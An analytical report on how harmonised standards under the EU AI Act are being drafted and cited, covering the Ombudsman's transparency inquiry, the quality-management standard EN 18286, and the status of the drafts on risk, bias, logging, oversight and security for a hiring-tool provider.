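Both counts could be accurate. Academia and civil society made up a quarter of the campaign group's sample, which seems to have covered about 144 people. The survey reached its majority by adding public authorities and "independents" to those two groups. An independent consultant may have technology companies as clients, so the campaign group wants consultants to disclose whom they represent.

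The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics on the interests represented in JTC 21. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The survey results are on the same platform, which is closed to the public, so outsiders cannot check how many experts replied or what counted as independent.

A head count also does not measure influence. A large company can pay an employee to attend every meeting, while the Commission acknowledged that the length and cost of the process make it hard for civil society to take part. It offsets some of this with grants for standards work of all kinds, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to ETUC, which represents workers. ETUC also leads the inclusiveness task group that ran the survey, and Small Business Standards, which represents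 small firms, chairs Working Group 2.

The Commission also defended the presence of industry, on the grounds that companies have the expertise needed to turn legal requirements into technical specifications and will be the main users of the standards. These are good reasons to include companies, but they do not establish how large their share should be.

Corporate Europe Observatory proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. It wanted public affiliations, disclosure of consultants' clients, published minutes and a better balance of interests. The Commission objected that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that this requirement would exclude any company that sells AI systems. It added that publishing more could affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, and that this effect would have to be assessed first. The first objection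 is weaker than it looks, because the Commission could ask for transparency, including disclosure of interests, without excluding companies that have a conflict.

### Two court rulings and what each side draws from them

Corporate Europe Observatory based its legal case on two judgments of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose from an Irish dispute over defective building material. The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. It reasoned in part that the Commission subjects the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and checks the result before citing it.

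The Commission refused a request from two non-profit organisations for copies of harmonised standards. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. It also said that the Commission plays a "central role" in the European standardisation system.

The campaign group concluded that if harmonised standards are law, they should be made openly and transparently. It also concluded that if the Commission has a central role, the Commission must ensure that the process respects the rule of law.

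The second conclusion forced the Commission to clarify its position. In January 2025 it had told the group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies wrote or how they worked. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found this difficult to reconcile with the case law in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025.

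In its reply, the Commission accepted responsibility for detailed monitoring and for assessing the final texts, but still not for their technical content. It said that seven of its officials were following JTC 21.

The Commission read the 2024 judgment narrowly on transparency. A standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so drafts, minutes and agendas are not part of EU law. The Commission concluded that the judgment created no public interest in disclosing them, and that it would have to refuse access to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

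That conclusion goes further than the judgment requires. The case concerned finished standards, and the European Ombudsman pointed out in April 2026 that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). The judgment therefore does not oblige the Commission to release these documents, as the campaign group would like. But it does not rule out an overriding public interest in releasing them, which is plausible for standards that affect fundamental rights.

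### The Ombudsman's decision

In the April letter, Anjinho also asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally require the standards bodies to be more transparent. The answer may change, because the Commission has since proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology.

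The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also noted that the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation.

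The Ombudsman was less satisfied with transparency. She stressed that it is important in any procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in implementing EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. Her decisions are not legally binding, so the Commission can decide how far to follow them. CEN and CENELEC were not themselves the subject of the inquiry.

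## The first cited standard and those still being drafted

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to complete every step from request to citation. It supports Article 17, so most of the rules about the AI system itself still have no cited standard.

### From enquiry to citation

JTC 21 started the project in October 2024. National members could vote and comment during the enquiry, which ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Adam Leon Smith counted 17 partner and liaison organisations that could also comment, including ETUC, ANEC and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies.

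CEN and CENELEC held a formal vote on EN 18286, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to their stage record for the standard. A May 2026 draft on logging supports this, because it refers to "FprEN 18286", and the extra F marks a final draft. EN 18286 therefore did not use the October 2025 shortcut, which lets CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote.

The normal route allowed the committee to change the text after the enquiry. In the BSI webinar *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) cite a note in the final draft that "provider" means the provider of a high-risk system. The enquiry draft didn't have this note, and its clauses on development and operation had fewer subdivisions.

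Sources differ on the date of approval. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) gives June, while Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives 12 July. The vote was probably in June and the formal adoption on 12 July. BSI's staff still described the standard as unpublished on 21 July, and the stage record lists 4 August as its publication date.

The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The Commission had said it would start its substantive review only once a standard was published. If CEN and CENELEC kept to the August date, that review took about ten weeks.

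### What a provider has to do

EN 18286 has seven groups of requirements. The descriptions below follow the enquiry draft, whose main clauses the final text keeps.

| Clause | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| 4. Quality management system | Lists the AI systems covered and the legal requirements they must meet, and writes a strategy for meeting them |
| 5. Management responsibility | Adopts a quality policy and gives named roles the authority to carry it out |
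| 6. Planning | Sets measurable objectives and deals with risks to the working of the quality system |
| 7. Support | Supplies resources and competent staff, and organises communication, including with authorities |
| 8. Product realisation | Controls risk, design, testing, data and documentation for each AI system |
| 9. Operation and control | Manages suppliers and changes, monitors systems after sale, reports serious incidents and corrects faults |
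| 10. Performance evaluation | Reviews whether the quality system works and improves it |

Clause 4 connects the standard to the rest of the Act by requiring the provider to choose how it will comply with each essential requirement. The provider may use cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solutions, or combine them. The draft gives the example of a fall detector manufacturer that relies on a method it developed itself after an in-depth risk assessment.

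Clause 8 requires verification and validation. To verify a system, the provider gathers objective evidence that it meets its specified requirements. To validate it, the provider must also show that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. A hiring tool might rank applicants exactly as specified and so pass verification, but fail validation because its criteria do not identify suitable staff.

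For risks to fundamental rights, the draft suggests consulting the people affected, testing in real conditions and asking independent experts. These suggestions appear in a note to a definition, and an informative annex gives a fuller procedure for consultation. Neither the note nor the annex creates a requirement by itself, so a provider has considerable freedom over whom it consults.

### How it differs from ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001

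ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, counts customers' expectations as part of quality. In EN 18286, quality means meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring tool that discriminates unlawfully would lack quality under EN 18286, even if every customer liked it.

The two standards also give less help with specific duties in Article 17. According to the comparison by Naderi and colleagues, neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 provides for a regulatory compliance strategy, serious incident reporting or communication with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for data management, but the organisation selects which controls to apply. Smith explained that a harmonised standard may not leave such choices to the provider.

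Naderi and colleagues describe EN 18286 as having two layers. Clauses 4 to 7 and 10 concern the organisation and overlap heavily with ISO/IEC 42001. Clauses 8 and 9 cover each AI system from design to retirement, much as ISO 13485 does for medical devices. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of its management system, but it needs new evidence for every high-risk product. BSI, which made this comparison, sells training and certification for these standards, but the clause headings support its main point.

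According to the same webinar, if a provider without high-risk systems used the standard, an auditor could assess about 47% of the clauses as written and another 37% after reinterpreting them. The remaining 16%, including the compliance strategy, have no content without the high-risk duties. Such a provider could adopt the working methods, but its certificate would show little about legal compliance.

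### Annex ZA and the gap in Article 40(1)

Annex ZA determines how far the presumption of conformity extends, so a provider has to check it for each point of Article 17(1) and for the documentation duty in Article 11(1). The provider still has to justify how it meets any element that the annex leaves out or marks as not covered.

Even with the annex, EN 18286 does not cover the whole Act. Clause 4 names risk management, data governance, human oversight and the other essential requirements, but only as matters for the compliance strategy. It refers the provider to other standards for the technical detail, and under the Commission's drafting rules such a reference does not count as coverage.

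Article 17 is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so it also falls outside the literal wording of Article 40(1), which names only Section 2. The recitals of the European Commission's June 2025 request are similarly narrow and mention a presumption only for Articles 9 to 15. The enquiry draft has the same problem, because its Annex ZA refers to "essential requirements", which the draft defines as those in Section 2.

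The Digital Omnibus on AI supports a broader reading. Its addition to Article 40(2) mentions both sections, which suggests that the legislators thought a standard could give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. But they did not change Article 40(1), which creates the presumption.

The broader reading is more persuasive because the Commission requested a standard specifically for Article 17, and citing it would achieve little if it gave no presumption of conformity with that article. A court could still prefer the literal wording of Article 40(1), in which case EN 18286 could support a presumption only for the parts of Article 11 that it covers and would otherwise be ordinary evidence of compliance. A careful provider will therefore keep a record showing how its quality system meets each point of Article 17(1).

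### Where the other drafts stand

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, lists the committee's main projects as of July 2026. Later information comes from the national bodies, whose comment periods can end months apart. Lithuania closed comments on cybersecurity on 14 July, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), while DIN (2026), the German standards body, accepted comments on human oversight until 7 October and on risk management until 11 November.

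| Subject | Article | Draft | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026; German comment period ended 11 November |
| Datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Logging for the AI Act | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry opened 28 May 2026 |
| General AI logging | 12 | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Enquiry opened 20 November 2025; listed as a final draft in May 2026 |
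| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | German comment period ended 7 October 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | None on the July list | Formerly planned as prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Lithuanian comment period ended 14 July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | Under development in July 2026 |

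Readers of older guides may misunderstand the number prEN 18229-2. The trustworthiness framework originally had two parts, the first on logging, transparency and human oversight and the second on accuracy and robustness. In March 2026 ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), a record from the Serbian standards body, showed a third part on transparency and human oversight. By July transparency and human oversight had separate parts, and the transparency part was numbered 18229-2. BSI's webinar that month still used the old division.

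The July list has no general draft on accuracy and robustness, although the Commission's request still requires one. Since the list covers only major projects, the work may continue under another number. The list includes prEN 18281, on evaluating computer vision systems, and an ISO/IEC project on language systems. Neither would give general rules for a tool that scores applicants from a table of data.

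CEN's records give planned publication dates of 30 March 2027 for the risk management standard and 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1. If the Commission again takes about ten weeks to cite them, it will do so in June and August. Providers of hiring tools would then have less than six months after the first citation, and less than four after the second, before their duties apply on 2 December 2027. The Commission will probably have to extend or replace its request, because it expires on 28 February 2027, before either planned publication date.

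### Risk management: who decides what is acceptable

CEN's draft standard *AI Risk Management* is based on product safety and expressly excludes risks to organisations. The provider starts from the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It then compares each risk with criteria it set in advance, reduces the risks and tests whether its measures work. Finally, it judges the remaining risks individually and then together, and keeps monitoring them after sale.

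The hardest choice for a provider is how much risk to accept. The draft requires objective criteria but sets no acceptable levels of risk. It defines acceptable risk by the current values of society, which a provider cannot simply measure. Two companies selling similar hiring tools could therefore follow the same process and tolerate different rates of wrongful rejection.

This approach is reasonable because no single level could suit a hiring tool, an exam-scoring system and a power grid. But it leaves the provider much of the discretion that harmonised standards should limit. An assessor can check that the criteria exist and that evidence supports them, but will find it harder to show that they are too lenient.

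Fundamental rights make the problem harder. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which can lawfully be restricted under certain conditions. Interference with a right counts as harm even if the person suffers no loss and never learns of it. A provider therefore cannot treat a lack of complaints as proof that its system is safe, or use the system's benefits to justify violating an absolute right.

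### Data and bias: which measure to use

The standard on datasets has to connect a provider's data checks to the risks the provider has identified. The main difficulty is deciding when data are good enough, since completeness and accuracy can each matter more in some uses than in others.

The bias standard has to deal with measures of fairness that conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women in a provider's test data meet the criteria for a job. A tool that selects exactly those people makes no errors for either group, but selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women. To select 50 from each group, it would have to reject ten men who meet the criteria and accept ten women who do not.

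Neither result is automatically fair. The criteria may be biased, for example if they penalise career breaks. The drafters must either say which measures to use in which circumstances or require the provider to justify its choice. Existing international documents, including ISO/IEC TS 12791, offer techniques for treating unwanted bias, but these do not determine which outcome the law requires.

### Logging: how much to keep, and for how long

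ISO/IEC 24970 would set out general logging capabilities and a common structure for the logged information. CEN's draft *prEN 18229-1* builds on it and adds what Article 12 requires. A system would have to record events automatically so that others can identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after sale and follow its operation. Remote biometric identification systems would also have to log details such as the reference database and the people who reviewed the results.

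The provider decides how much traceability it needs based on the hazardous situations it has identified. If the harm could be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. This could take years for a hiring tool, because discrimination may become visible only across thousands of decisions. But the logs may contain personal data about every applicant, and keeping them longer increases the risk to privacy. The drafters have to balance traceability against privacy without knowing how long a particular harm will stay hidden.

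The drafts on logging and risk management also depend on each other. Each lists the other as a normative reference, a document whose content forms part of its own requirements. The logging draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970 as well. These links resemble the chains of references that the Commission told drafters to avoid, and a change to one text may force changes in another. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 had no normative references, which probably made that standard easier to finish first.

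The definition of harm has also changed. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 took its definition from an early version of prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management, and included damage to property or the environment. By May 2026, the definition in prEN 18228 covered such damage only where it could injure people or interfere with their rights.

CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a technical report, TR 18347, that JTC 21 is preparing to explain the main terms and how the standards fit together. TR 18347 will contain no requirements or guidance and will give no presumption of conformity.

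### Transparency, oversight, accuracy and security

The transparency standard has to specify what the provider tells the organisation that uses its system. With too little information, that organisation cannot interpret the system's scores, but it may miss important warnings in a long technical manual. The drafters therefore need a way to check both whether the provider supplied the information and whether the intended readers understand it.

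Human oversight raises a similar problem. A recruiter who can override a ranking may still approve nearly every result. To show that oversight is effective, a provider would have to test whether people notice and correct the system's mistakes, ideally under realistic time pressure. A requirement for an override button would be much easier to assess, but meeting it would show only that people can intervene, not that they do so when needed.

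The unresolved issue for accuracy is who sets the pass mark, since no common threshold suits every use and a provider could set its own too low. The choice of test conditions is a further issue for robustness, because a system that performs well on clean data may fail when the data contain errors or come from a new group of people.

The cybersecurity draft covers organisational and technical measures throughout the life of a high-risk system, including ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. Its tests have to be reproducible, which is difficult because attackers keep changing their methods. A fixed list of attacks would soon be out of date, and a general duty to resist all attacks would be too vague for assessors to check.

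The standard on conformity assessment needs procedures that are simple enough for a small provider to apply and strict enough to make a self-assessment credible. It also depends on the other standards, because they supply the technical criteria that an assessor checks a product against.

### A provider of a hiring tool in December 2026

A company that sells a hiring tool can already adopt EN 18286. On the broader reading of Article 40, it may presume that its quality management system, including its procedures for handling data, monitoring the tool after sale and reporting serious incidents, meets Article 17 as far as Annex ZA covers that article. It may also presume that it meets the documentation duty in Article 11 as far as the annex covers it.

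It has no presumption for the remaining requirements and has to justify its own solutions:

- **Article 9:** its risk assessment and its limits for acceptable risk, including the risk of discrimination.
- **Article 10:** its choice of data, its tests for bias and the measure of fairness it used.
- **Article 12:** the events it logs and the arrangements for keeping those logs.
- **Article 13:** the instructions it gives employers and the evidence that they can interpret the scores.
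- **Article 14:** the means by which recruiters can question and override a ranking.
- **Article 15:** its accuracy metrics, its robustness tests and its defences against attack.

The drafts can help with several of these, but the company has to buy them. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the German and English draft on risk management and €105.20 for the one on human oversight. The final texts may differ, so the company should record in its compliance strategy which version it used and why its solution meets the Act. It can then revise the entry when the Commission cites a standard.

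If a market surveillance authority later investigated the tool for bias, poor oversight or inaccuracy, the company would have to rely on its own evidence.
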